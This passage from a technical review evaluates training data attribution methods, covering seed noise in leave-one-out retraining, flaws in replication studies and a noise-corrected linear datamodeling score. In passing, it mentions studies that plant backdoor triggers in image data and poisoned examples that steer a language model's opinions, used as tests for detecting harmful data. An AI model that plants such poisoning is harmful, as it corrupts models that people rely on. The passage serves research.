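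Another way to get a steadier ranking is to measure a different quantity. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) averages an example's effect over many random subsets of the data, whereas leave-one-out retraining always starts from the full set. The resulting rankings had an average Spearman correlation of about 0.856 under training noise, compared with about 0.038 for rankings by Shapley value, which weights subsets of different sizes differently. However, the more stable score does not measure leave-one-out influence, because an example can matter in small subsets and be redundant in the full dataset.

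The other remedy replaced the retraining test. Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted a backdoor in the training data by adding a small trigger pattern to 100 images of the digit 0 and relabelling them as 1. A network trained this way learns to classify any image with the trigger as a 1. They then took 100 test images of 0 with the same trigger and checked whether each attribution method gave the poisoned training images more influence than the clean ones. With scores averaged over 20 models, all the methods passed on MNIST, but only Grad-Cos and two versions of TracIn passed on CoMNIST.

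This test is useful for finding harmful data. *f-INE* also tests on poisoned data, using examples that steer the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. But success at detection doesn't show that a method predicts retraining correctly. If a network learns the same trigger from 100 images, it can still learn it from the other 99 when one is deleted. Each poisoned image therefore probably has a small leave-one-out influence, and a method that correctly predicted this could fail the detection test.

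Karthikeyan and Søgaard made a similar point with a simple classifier. Deleting either of two neighbouring points hardly moved the boundary between the classes, but deleting both moved it a lot. They used the example to criticise leave-one-out influence, which is fair if the aim is to find everything responsible for a prediction. But influence functions approximate leave-one-out influence, so they should give redundant points low scores too. The detection test also favours methods that measure similarity, because the poisoned images share a trigger and a wrong label and are likely to have similar gradients.

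### Comparing the effect of a deletion with the noise

An example's average influence doesn't show how consistent its effect is. *f-INE* describes two harmful training examples. Deleting one always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting the other raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. They have the same expected influence, but someone who retrains once will usually see an improvement only from deleting the first.

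*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) therefore examines the spread of leave-one-out results as well as their mean. The experiments used two datasets small enough to delete every training image in turn. One had 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 900 test images. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. The main network was a CNN with two convolutional layers, which reached about 97% test accuracy on the MNIST task but only about 38% on CIFAR-10.

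For each deletion, they trained ten networks from scratch and kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs of each, giving 50 models. They did the same with the full training set. In one version of the experiment, the ten runs had different initial weights. In the other, the runs had the same initial weights but differed in the order and grouping of the training images.

They then calculated a p-value for each pair of a training image and a test image. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the measured one if the true mean change were zero. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. The table gives the mean p-values over all pairs.

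| Dataset and source of randomness | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.236 |

(For leave-one-out retraining on CIFAR-10 with different batch orders, the paper gives 0.487 in one table and 0.623 in two others.)

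Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often hides the effect of a single training image, and that initial weights contribute more of this noise than batch order does. Leave-one-out results were also noisy on CIFAR-10, where the classifiers were wrong on most test images, so nearly perfect classifiers can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues considered Grad-Cos overconfident because its scores were much more consistent than the retraining results they were supposed to predict.

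Jordan lists studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether initial weights or data order cause more variation between training runs. He also lists one that found as much variation from changing a single bit of the initial weights as from changing everything. He reproduced that finding, although it depended on how long he trained. Deleting a training example is also a small change that training can amplify, so part of the deletion's measured effect may be arbitrary even when the initial weights and data order stay fixed.

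### Model size and the number of training images

Nguyen and colleagues also reported that leave-one-out results are noisier in more complex models. On the MNIST task, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer CNN to 0.370 for a three-layer CNN and 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger network that they fine-tuned from a pretrained model.

The comparison between the two CNNs is doubtful. The main text describes the runs as differing in batch order, but the appendix lists the three-layer runs as having different initial weights. If the appendix is right, the three-layer CNN should be compared with the two-layer CNN under different initial weights. The p-values are then 0.331 and 0.370 on MNIST, and 0.692 and 0.687 on CIFAR-10, so the extra layer made almost no difference.

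The difference for the transformer is much larger, and both parts of the paper describe its runs as varying the batch order. The transformer's size may still not be the cause. Nguyen and colleagues trained only about 600,000 added weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer CNN has. The transformer was also pretrained on other image data, so one image out of 150 may have affected it less. A weak signal can produce a high p-value, as can strong noise.

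The number of training images had an irregular effect. When runs differed in their initial weights, the mean p-value on the MNIST task was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. It was 0.761 for a sample of pairs from the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that variation first rises and then falls as datasets grow, but with ten runs per setting, much of the irregularity could be due to chance.

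They also found some pairs with low p-values in every CNN experiment, and practically none with the transformer. They recommended using and testing attribution only on such pairs, which is sensible if the pairs are really stable. But even if no training image had any effect, a valid test would give 5% of all pairs p-values below 0.05, or 6,750 of the 135,000 pairs in the MNIST task. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would show whether the same pairs stay stable.

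### Problems with the p-values

The p-values are too low because the standard error behind them is too small. To estimate the spread, Nguyen and colleagues compared each of the 50 models trained without an image with each of the 50 models trained on all the data. Their formula treats the resulting 2,500 differences as independent measurements, but they came from only 100 models, each of which appeared in 50 differences. Even if the 50 models in each group were independent, the formula would make the standard error about seven times too small. The error is larger than that because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very similar. If the five checkpoints from a run were practically identical, the standard error would be about 16 times too small.

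The crossed comparison also has the opposite effect, making the p-values too high, because it adds the differences between seeds to the estimated spread. Each network trained without an image had a counterpart that started from the same weights and trained on all the images. Comparing only within these pairs would cancel the effect that the initial weights had on both networks.

Judging by the reported numbers, this second effect can be large. Under the published formula, a p-value of 0.69 corresponds to a mean change of about 0.01 standard deviations of the loss. If the two groups of models were independent, chance alone would typically produce a mean change of about 0.2 standard deviations. So either the counterparts had very similar losses, or the calculation differed from the formula. Either way, nobody can convert these p-values into a noise-to-signal ratio or a cap.

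Averaging the p-values also hides how they vary across pairs. A mean of 0.331 could come from a dataset in which every pair is moderately noisy, or from one in which a third of the pairs have a clear effect and the rest have none. A mean below 0.05 doesn't establish an effect for any particular pair, and many pairs could have real effects even when the mean is above 0.05.

The p-values also test whether an image's influence differs from zero, whereas the correlation in the retraining test depends on whether the influences of different images differ from one another. If deleting any of the 150 MNIST images raised the loss on a test image by exactly the same amount, every p-value would be tiny, but there would be no ranking to predict. A similar shared effect may have contributed to the 0.025 for MNIST with different batch orders. All 150 deletions are compared with the same full-data models,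 so a chance error in the loss of those models would appear as an effect of every deletion.

### Mean influence against mean retraining results

Nguyen and colleagues averaged both the leave-one-out results and the influence estimates over their models, and the two sets of means didn't correlate. The means of Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos didn't correlate with the leave-one-out means either. This is the most damaging result for influence functions, because averaging should have raised the correlation if seed noise were the only problem.

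Averaging ten runs might not have made the ground truth reliable enough. Ten runs are few, and the five checkpoints per run add little independent information. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's single-seed reliabilities offer a rough guide, although their datasets were different. If the reliability of one run is 0.043, averaging ten runs raises it to 0.31, which caps the correlation with influence estimates at 0.56. If it is 0.008, averaging ten runs raises it to 0.07, and the cap is 0.27. Nguyen and colleagues could have estimated the reliability from their own data by correlating the average of five runs with the average of the other five. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the lack of correlation comes from inaccurate estimates, a noisy ground truth, or both.

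They also calculated the correlation across all pairs of training and test images together. Errors in the full-data models cancel when the correlation is calculated for a single test image, but they differ between test images, so they can lower the combined correlation.

Among pairs whose leave-one-out results had p-values of at most 0.05, the rank correlation between mean estimates and mean leave-one-out results was higher than in the whole dataset, as the noise explanation predicts. But it was still weak, which suggests that inaccurate estimates or a mismatch between the two quantities also played a part. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the p-values picked out stable pairs.

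Nguyen and colleagues also found that the gradient-based estimates correlated considerably with the change in loss after one additional training step on the example. This would fit a mismatch between what the estimates and leave-one-out retraining measure. They concluded that the gradient-based methods describe a small local change to a trained network, while leave-one-out retraining changes the whole course of training. Bae and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about influence functions.

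The standard deviations agreed better than the means did. For every method except Grad-Cos, pairs with highly variable estimates also tended to have highly variable leave-one-out results. This pattern could help users recognise scores they shouldn't trust, although it may arise partly because the networks are generally uncertain about some test images.

### Self-influence is more stable

Some influence scores vary less between seeds than those of Karthikeyan and Søgaard. Researchers who look for mislabelled or unusual training data often use self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on its own loss. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) compares self-influence rankings from three seeds on SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, and reports Spearman correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

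In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested larger language models and changed the seed for the initial weights, the data order and the batch size together. They used influence functions, approximating the Hessian by its most important directions. For LongT5, a 220-million-parameter model fine-tuned to answer questions, the Spearman correlation between two runs was between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on which layers they included. For a smaller translation model trained from scratch, it was between 0.73 and 0.77.

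Self-influence is easier to reproduce than the influence of one example on another, so these figures are consistent with the earlier ones. The influence of one example on another can be positive or negative and depends on how their gradients line up. With a positive definite Hessian, self-influence is never negative and depends mainly on the size of the example's own gradient. Unusual or mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients in every run, so self-influence differs a lot between examples, and these differences tend to persist across runs. Fine-tuning probably helped too, since both LongT5 runs began from the same pretrained model.

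Stability fell when the model itself changed. The correlation dropped to 0.43–0.63 between LongT5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters. When Bejan and colleagues kept the size and changed the type of attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text, it fell to 0.29–0.59. Averaging over seeds of a single architecture wouldn't remove these differences.

Stable scores also missed some real errors. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the labels, up to 94% of the altered examples were in the top 30% by self-influence. They then examined 205 examples that human experts had checked. None of the naturally mislabeled examples were in the top 20%, and most of them had low or middling scores.

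All of these figures measure agreement between estimates, not whether retraining would confirm them. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses retraining to measure how much better language models do on a text when it was in their training data. Scores from 192 models had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.992 with scores from the full set of 400. The 192 models were part of the 400, but if the scores were pure noise, that overlap would produce a correlation of only about 0.69. Given enough models, retraining can therefore measure very consistently how training on a text affects performance on that same text. The effect of one training example on a different test example is usually much smaller, and for the letters A and B in CoMNIST, averaging over 20 models was not enough to detect it.

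## Repeating the original experiments and checking the procedure

Most of the seed noise measured so far came from networks trained from scratch, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi retrained from stored weights. Testing whether seeds explain their low correlations therefore requires repeating their experiments. Epifano and colleagues did this on Iris, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Iris, they found no sign that larger networks gave worse estimates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimates failed again for the larger networks, and they suspected the testing procedure.

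### Fifty repeats on Iris

Basu and colleagues reported that correlations on Iris fell as networks grew wider or deeper, but gave no statistical test. Epifano and colleagues varied the width of a single hidden layer and, separately, the number of five-unit hidden layers, repeating every condition 50 times. They trained and retrained for as long as Basu and colleagues had, and again used the flower with the highest loss as the test example.

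They trained networks with and without weight decay, and added two methods that might make the results depend less on the initial weights. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training. A Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value.

An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. Weight decay raised the correlation, and weight averaging raised it only in networks without weight decay. The Bayesian networks had the highest correlations in almost all cases.

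The reported statistics contain two contradictions. The text gives p > 0.5 for all cases, while a figure caption gives p > 0.05. The difference matters because a p-value of 0.06 would fit the caption but be close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The text also reports that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises significantly with width and depth, as in the original paper, but the caption reports no difference. Epifano and colleagues published the article in *Neural Networks* in March 2023 and posted a revised preprint two weeks later. Both versions contain the same results and contradictions.

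The non-significant result is decent evidence against a large effect of size under the procedure used in the replication. Fifty repeats should be enough to detect a drop as large as the original one, from 0.82 to 0.56. If correlations varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 50 would have a standard error of 0.06, less than a quarter of that drop. But the result doesn't prove that size has no effect. Analysis of variance treats the sizes as unordered groups, so it can miss a gradual decline that a test for a trend would find.

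### Differences between the two Iris procedures

Epifano and colleagues describe their retraining as a replication of the original procedure, but the two papers differ in several ways.

| | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training points compared | Top 16.6% by influence, at most 25 | 40 with the highest training loss |
| Layers retrained | No restriction mentioned | Top layer only |
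| Influence estimates | Exact Hessian, all parameters | Stochastic approximation, last layer only |
| Damping | 0.001 when the Hessian had no inverse | 0.01 |
| Repeats | None reported | 50 |

The most serious difference is the restriction to the top layer, which converts the lower layers' features into class scores. If the lower layers stay fixed and the network uses the standard cross-entropy loss, retraining the top layer amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem. Basu and colleagues varied width and depth to see how well influence functions work when the loss isn't convex, and retraining only the top layer removes most of that difficulty. Adding hidden layers can still change the features, but the retraining problem stays convex at any depth.

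Selecting training points by loss also changes the retraining test. Koh and Liang showed that in logistic regression a training point's influence is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. High-loss points therefore tend to be influential, but their effect on a particular test example also depends on how their features relate to that example's features. The 40 flowers with the highest loss may not be the 40 that matter most for the chosen test flower.

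Both papers may therefore be right. Influence estimates could get worse as networks get larger when the whole network is retrained, but not when only the top layer is retrained.

### Why seed noise can't explain a low correlation on Iris

Each of the 50 repeats began with a different original network. Retraining then used warm starts and full-batch descent, which involved almost no randomness, so the final weights depended only on the stored weights and on which example was missing. Deleting the same flower twice in the same repeat would change the test loss by the same amount both times.

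Rounding errors are a possible exception, since Jordan found that changing one bit of the initial weights can alter a whole training run. But those runs started from random weights. Near a stable minimum, gradient descent tends to shrink small differences, and a researcher can check this by retraining twice with the same data deleted.

The noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ within an Iris test is zero, so the reliability is 1 and a perfect estimator of the seed-specific effect would score 1. Random error in retraining therefore can't have lowered the correlation of 0.508 that Basu and colleagues found without weight decay. Either the estimates were inaccurate, or retraining measured something other than what the formula describes.

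Seeds can still explain why correlations differ between experiments. Each seed leads to a different minimum with its own gradients and Hessian, and the formula may work better at some minima than at others. Single networks with 8 and 50 units could easily differ for this reason, so Epifano and colleagues were right to want repeats before drawing conclusions about size. But averaging over 50 repeats doesn't remove a source of error present in all of them.

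Both papers found better estimates with weight decay, and seed noise within the test can't explain that either. A likely reason is that cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights once a network classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up the top layer's weights always lowers the loss further. Training then stops on a gentle slope where the Hessian is nearly singular. Weight decay creates a minimum at finite weights. If so, the formula's assumptions fail without weight decay even when only one layer is retrained.

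### The failure in larger networks replicated

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues used a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, all with weight decay of 0.001, and Bayesian networks for comparison. They repeated each experiment ten times. The test image was again the one with the highest loss, and they deleted the 40 training images whose estimated influence was largest in absolute value. The original experiments on these datasets also used 40 images, so the number of deleted points differs from the original only on Iris.

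Only the small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The correlation dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew, and Bayesian networks did no better than the other large models. One unusual seed therefore does not explain the low scores in larger networks.

Epifano and colleagues called their findings on these datasets congruent with the original ones, but their results were worse. Basu and colleagues had Spearman correlations between 0.44 and 0.69 for LeNet and VGG13 on the two datasets. All four differ significantly from zero, as any correlation above about 0.31 does with 40 points. Basu and colleagues also trained LeNet on MNIST with four optimizers, the algorithms that update the weights, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11. That spread is about what chance produces with 40 points.

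The difference probably isn't due to too few repeats. If chance scatter between the 40 points were the only source of variation, the average of ten correlations would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a true correlation of 0.4 would be obvious. Either the correlations in the replication were close to zero, or they varied a great deal between repeats.

Using only the last layer to estimate influence may explain the low correlation. Epifano and colleagues computed influence from the last layer's gradients alone, but for MNIST and CIFAR-10 they didn't specify whether they also retrained only that layer. If they retrained all the layers, the estimates left out most of what changed. A low correlation would then be evidence against last-layer estimates, but only weak evidence against influence functions computed for the whole network.

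Unlike the Iris experiments, these could contain seed noise within each test, because training on large datasets usually shuffles the examples into small batches. Measuring that noise would require retraining several times without the same image, using a different batch order each time. Neither paper reports this test, and repeating the whole experiment would not replace it.

### What a Spearman correlation of 0.85 can hide

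Epifano and colleagues also criticised the use of Spearman correlation. They plotted predicted and measured changes for a small network trained on Iris and the fully connected network trained on MNIST. The Spearman correlation was about 0.85 for both networks, even though the predicted and measured values matched closely on Iris, apart from their scale, and differed considerably on MNIST.

They suggested that Spearman correlation is misleading when the relationship isn't monotonic, meaning that larger predictions don't consistently go with larger effects. This explanation is weak because Spearman correlation measures how close a relationship is to monotonic, so a relationship far from monotonic should score low.

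The high score on MNIST has better explanations. The figure caption calls 0.85 an "absolute" Spearman correlation without defining the term. If it means the absolute value of the coefficient, a network whose predictions are in nearly reverse order would also score 0.85. If it means a correlation between the absolute sizes of the predicted and actual changes, the score ignores whether the estimator got the signs right. An ordinary Spearman correlation of the signed changes would avoid both problems.

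The choice of training images can also give a high score to an estimator that can tell helpful images from harmful ones but cannot rank the images within each group. Selecting images by absolute influence favours the strongly helpful and strongly harmful ones and leaves out those in between. Suppose 20 of the 40 images are helpful and 20 harmful, and an estimator gets every sign right but orders the images at random within each group. Its expected Spearman correlation is 0.75. With 30 images of one kind and 10 of the other, it is 0.56.

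Both kinds of correlation also ignore the overall scale of the estimates, which matters to anyone who wants to know how much the loss will change. If every estimate were half the true effect, both correlations would still be 1. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing examples even in logistic regression, when there are many parameters relative to the number of examples. Plotting the measured changes against the predicted ones and reporting the slope would reveal this kind of error.

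### Testing only the highest-scoring training points

Selecting training points by their estimated influence can raise or lower the correlation a lot. Let $\rho$ be the Pearson correlation over all training points, and suppose that predicted and measured effects follow a joint normal distribution. If selection multiplies the standard deviation of the predictions by $u$, the correlation among the selected points is

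$$r=\frac{\rho\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}.$$

The table applies this to 40 points chosen from 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set. Choosing the largest predictions regardless of sign gives a sample with both large positive and large negative values, and $u$ is about 3.7. The largest positive predictions alone are all similar, so $u$ is only about 0.25.

| Correlation over all training points | 40 largest, ignoring sign | 40 largest positive |
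|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.32 |

A poor estimator tested on the images with the largest predictions of either sign can easily score higher than a good one tested only on those with the largest positive predictions. The actual gap may be smaller than it is under a normal distribution, because real influence scores often include a few extreme values, which would make the largest positive predictions differ more from one another. Koh and Liang ignored the sign when selecting images, as did Epifano and colleagues. Basu and colleagues describe theirs as the top influential ones, which could mean either rule. Comparing results across papers is risky unless the selection rule is the same.

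This kind of test also can't detect examples that have a large effect but a low score, because nobody deletes them. To learn whether influence functions find the most important examples, a researcher would also have to retrain without some randomly chosen training points.

### Testing one high-loss example

The choice of test example also affects the score. The main experiments of Basu and colleagues with weight decay covered 11 combinations of network and dataset. In nine of them, the Spearman correlation was higher for the test image with the highest loss than for the one with median loss. The replication reports only the highest-loss image, which probably makes influence functions look better than they would on a typical image.

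Choosing the test image with the highest loss also makes networks hard to compare, because that image can differ between networks and, in a repeated experiment, between seeds. Since correlations varied widely between test digits even within one small network, some of the differences between LeNet and VGG13 could come from testing them on different images. Averaging over a fixed set of test images would avoid this, and the same retrained networks can be used for every image as long as the researcher doesn't choose new training points to delete for each one.

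### Drift during warm-start retraining

Epifano and colleagues next plotted the test loss after every epoch of retraining. The loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST with the small fully connected network. They took the jumps as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, which would break the assumptions of influence functions.

Jumps in test loss don't prove this, because retraining minimises the training loss, and the loss on one difficult test image can change a lot while the average loss hardly changes. The optimizer may also have caused the jumps. Epifano and colleagues used Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradient and so can take full-sized steps even where the gradient is tiny. If they restarted it at its initial learning rate, the weights could have moved away from their stored values before settling again. Recording the training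 loss and the distance from the stored weights would help distinguish these cases.

Even if it doesn't leave the minimum, a network that hasn't converged will keep learning during retraining. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier. When they removed one point in a corner, the influence estimate changed the decision boundary near that point, while retraining moved the whole boundary to fit the other points better. They consider this extra learning a nuisance and argue that, to the extent that it causes the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining, influence functions may be more useful than retraining.

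Koh and Liang had argued that extra learning does no harm if it is the same for every deletion. A short calculation shows where this breaks down. Let $\theta_s$ be the stored parameters and $g=\nabla R(\theta_s)$ the gradient that remains because training stopped early. If the researcher retrains without deleting anything, the parameters drift by about $d=-H^{-1}g$. If the researcher also deletes $z$, they shift by a further $\delta$, where

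$$H\delta\approx\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z,\theta_s+d).$$

This is the usual influence formula, except that the gradient is evaluated at the end of the drift, $\theta_s+d$, rather than at the stored parameters. The gradient of the test loss changes in the same way. The shared drift $d$ cancels in the correlation, as Koh and Liang claimed, but the changes in the gradients don't. If a training image goes from badly fitted to well fitted during retraining, its gradient shrinks, and an influence estimate made before retraining will be too large.

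A simple remedy for this part of the problem is to retrain once with the full dataset and compute the influence estimates from the resulting network. Measuring the effect of every deletion against that network also removes the shared drift from the measured changes.

With random batches, the drift also differs between retrainings. Reusing the seed may not prevent this, because removing one example can completely change the shuffled order. Averaging over several batch orders would reduce this noise, but the systematic error from the change in the gradients would remain.

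Basu and colleagues tried to check how far their ImageNet network was from converging. Its average gradient norm was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. But they averaged over batches of 128 images, and the gradients of small batches don't vanish even at a minimum of the full training loss. The comparison suggests their network was fairly ordinary, but it doesn't show that either network had converged.

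### Single-example effects shrink as datasets grow

The last criticism is that deleting one example from a large dataset hardly changes the parameters. Epifano and colleagues suggested that a first-order formula may not be precise enough to predict such small changes, and recommended using higher-order formulas or deleting groups of examples.

The change from deleting one example is small, which is a problem for the retraining test but should help the formula. Near a well-behaved minimum, the first-order estimate is proportional to $1/n$ and the largest term it leaves out is proportional to $1/n^2$, so the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows. A second-order term would matter more when the researcher deletes many examples at once.

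Retraining noise doesn't shrink in the same way. If its variance stays constant while the effects of deletions shrink as $1/n$, the noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ grows as $n^2$. Iris has 150 examples and MNIST has 60,000, 400 times as many, so the same noise variance would make $\lambda$ 160,000 times larger. This is a rough guide, because the networks and the noise also differ between datasets.

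The number of retraining runs needed grows just as quickly. If the acceptable error shrinks along with the effect, then by the inverse-square rule of Hammoudeh and Lowd, one example needs on the order of $n^2$ runs and the whole training set needs on the order of $n^3$.

Deleting examples in groups increases the signal relative to the noise. If the $k$ examples in a group have similar effects that simply add up, the signal becomes $k$ times larger and $\lambda$ falls by a factor of $k^2$. In randomly chosen groups, helpful and harmful examples partly cancel, and $\lambda$ falls by a factor of about $k$. But a low score for a large group could come from error in the first-order approximation rather than from noise.

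### What the flaws in the test imply

Epifano and colleagues concluded that, because the validation procedure is flawed, there is no evidence that explanations from influence functions are inaccurate. They admitted that they couldn't determine exactly where or why the procedure fails. In his doctoral dissertation, *Better Models for High-Stakes Tasks*, Epifano (2023) made the stronger claim that influence functions are "fairly robust across domains".

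The replication doesn't support the stronger claim. If the test is invalid for large networks, the accuracy of their influence estimates is unknown, because the low scores don't prove the estimates wrong and nothing in the experiments shows they are right. The only significant correlation outside Iris was for a small network, and it came from the same procedure that the paper calls flawed.

Even the more cautious conclusion goes too far, because it treats the test as equally unreliable on every dataset. Drift, random batches and tiny effects are plausible problems on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and especially ImageNet. But on Iris, retraining was repeatable and settled smoothly in the example that Basu and colleagues plotted, and each flower had a weight of nearly 1%. The low correlations they found on Iris without weight decay are evidence that the estimates really do differ from the results of retraining,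 at least for small networks that violate the formula's assumptions.

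## Retraining on random subsets and correcting the score for noise

Noise in retraining can hide the effect of deleting a single example, so researchers often test attribution methods by retraining on random halves of the training set, where the effects of thousands of missing examples add up. Vary and colleagues trained about 28,000 networks on random halves of three datasets to measure how much noise remains. The remaining noise lowers the methods' scores considerably on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on two language tasks.

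### The linear datamodeling score

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tried to predict a network's output on a test image solely from which training images it had seen. They trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each test image they then fitted a linear model, called a datamodel, with one weight for every training image. To predict the output of a network trained on a given subset, they added up the weights of the images in that subset. On new random halves, these predictions correlated above 0.99 with outputs averaged over 100 networks trained on each half.

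That correlation is computed over all test images together, and it partly reflects networks being more confident about some images than others. A prediction that ignored the training subset and always gave each image's average output could also score well.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by calculating the correlation separately for each test example. Its linear datamodeling score (LDS) works for any attribution method that gives each training example a score.

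1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
2. Train five networks with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on a test example.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the summed scores and the average outputs over the 100 subsets.
5. Do the same for 2,000 test examples and average the correlations.

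This takes 500 training runs, which then serve for every test example and every attribution method. In symbols, the score for a test example $q$ is

$$\text{LDS}(q)=\operatorname{Spearman}_{j}\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}f_q(S_j,s_{jr}),\ \sum_{i\in S_j}G_i\right),$$

where $f_q(S_j,s_{jr})$ is the output of a network trained on subset $S_j$ with seed $s_{jr}$, and $G_i$ is the attribution score of training example $i$. A positive $G_i$ here means that including the example raises the output.

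Averaging over seeds estimates the expected output, so the LDS tests for expected influence rather than influence under a particular seed. The definition in *Daunce* (2025) states this explicitly, along with the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up.

### Why random halves strengthen the signal

Let $a_i$ be the amount that example $i$ adds to the expected output when it is in the training set, and suppose these effects add up exactly. Their variance across the training set, $\sigma_a^2$, is the signal variance when a researcher deletes randomly chosen examples one at a time. If the researcher instead removes $k$ random examples out of $n$, the variance of the total effect is

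$$\frac{k(n-k)}{n-1}\,\sigma_a^2\approx k\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\sigma_a^2.$$

This variance is largest at $k=n/2$, where it is about $n/4$ times the variance for single deletions. For CIFAR-10 the factor is 12,500, half the number of images removed, because two random halves share half their images on average. If retraining is equally noisy in both tests, the noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ is 12,500 times smaller when deleting halves than when deleting single images.

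Under the same assumption, a noise-free test on random halves would give the same correlation between scores and effects as deleting each of the $n$ examples in turn and retraining with unlimited seeds. Going from single examples to random halves multiplies the variance of the effects, the variance of the scores and their covariance by the same factor, which cancels in the Pearson correlation. This equivalence depends on the effects adding up.

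### The noise that remains

Vary and colleagues built large collections of retrained networks, which they call retraining banks, to compare estimates of the LDS that take little compute with much more precise ones. The first bank contains ResNet-9 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The second contains copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on 25,000 examples from QNLI, where the task is to classify whether a sentence answers a question. The third contains copies of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2.

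The last two columns of the table follow from the attenuation formula. They give the factor by which noise multiplies the true Pearson correlation.

| Dataset | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Test examples | Median noise-to-signal ratio | Factor with one seed | Factor with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 400 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
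| WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed affects a typical test image more than changing which half of the training set is used, even though the latter replaces thousands of training images. With the usual five seeds, a perfect predictor would score only 0.77. On the two language tasks, five seeds remove nearly all of the attenuation. The ratios are medians, so half of the test examples in each dataset are noisier than this.

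The starting weights probably explain much of the difference. Every ResNet began from new random weights, while all the GPT-2 models began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The BERT models also shared their pretrained weights. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that initial weights add more noise than batch order. However, the datasets and architectures also differed.

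Published scores can be hard to compare because papers use different numbers of seeds. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) uses 64 random halves with three seeds each. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds each. At CIFAR-10's median ratio, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.34 with three seeds and 0.49 with 100.

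### Correcting the score

Vary and colleagues estimated the size of the noise and subtracted it, rather than averaging it away with many seeds. Their algorithm applies Spearman's correction to one test example at a time.

1. Retrain at least twice on each subset with independent seeds, and average the outputs.
2. Calculate how much the outputs vary between seeds within each subset. The average over subsets estimates the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
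3. Calculate how much the average outputs vary between subsets. This variance contains both the signal and the remaining noise, so subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to estimate the signal variance.
4. Divide the covariance between summed scores and average outputs by the standard deviation of the scores and the estimated standard deviation of the signal.

At CIFAR-10's median ratio, noise makes up about 63% of the variance in an average over two seeds. Subtracting that noise raises the correlation by 65%. The method needs at least two seeds per subset, because you can't tell from a single run how much of the output is due to the seed.

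The correction also makes better use of a fixed number of training runs. Without it, a researcher has to split the runs between more seeds per subset, which reduce attenuation, and more subsets, which reduce chance scatter. Vary and colleagues proved that the error of the plain average shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs when the researcher balances the two well. With the correction, two seeds per subset are enough, and the error shrinks with the square root. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as many runs instead of 1,000.

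The experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10, uncorrected scores levelled off below the reference score, and a bias remained even with 20 seeds per subset. Corrected scores from two seeds kept getting closer to the reference as the number of subsets grew. The reference scores came from separate retraining seeds, so the agreement doesn't come from using the same networks twice.

They also used two seeds to reproduce the score that five seeds would have given, including the noise. This is useful for comparison with older papers and took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than training five networks per subset.

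The algorithm returns a correlation of zero when noise makes the estimated signal variance zero or negative. In the experiments, Vary and colleagues also kept the estimated signal variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This minimum prevents extreme values, but with two seeds it leaves some attenuation for test examples with a ratio above 6.

### Too few subsets also lower the score

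Spearman correlation has a second downward bias that more seeds can't remove. With a small number of subsets $M$, its expected value is

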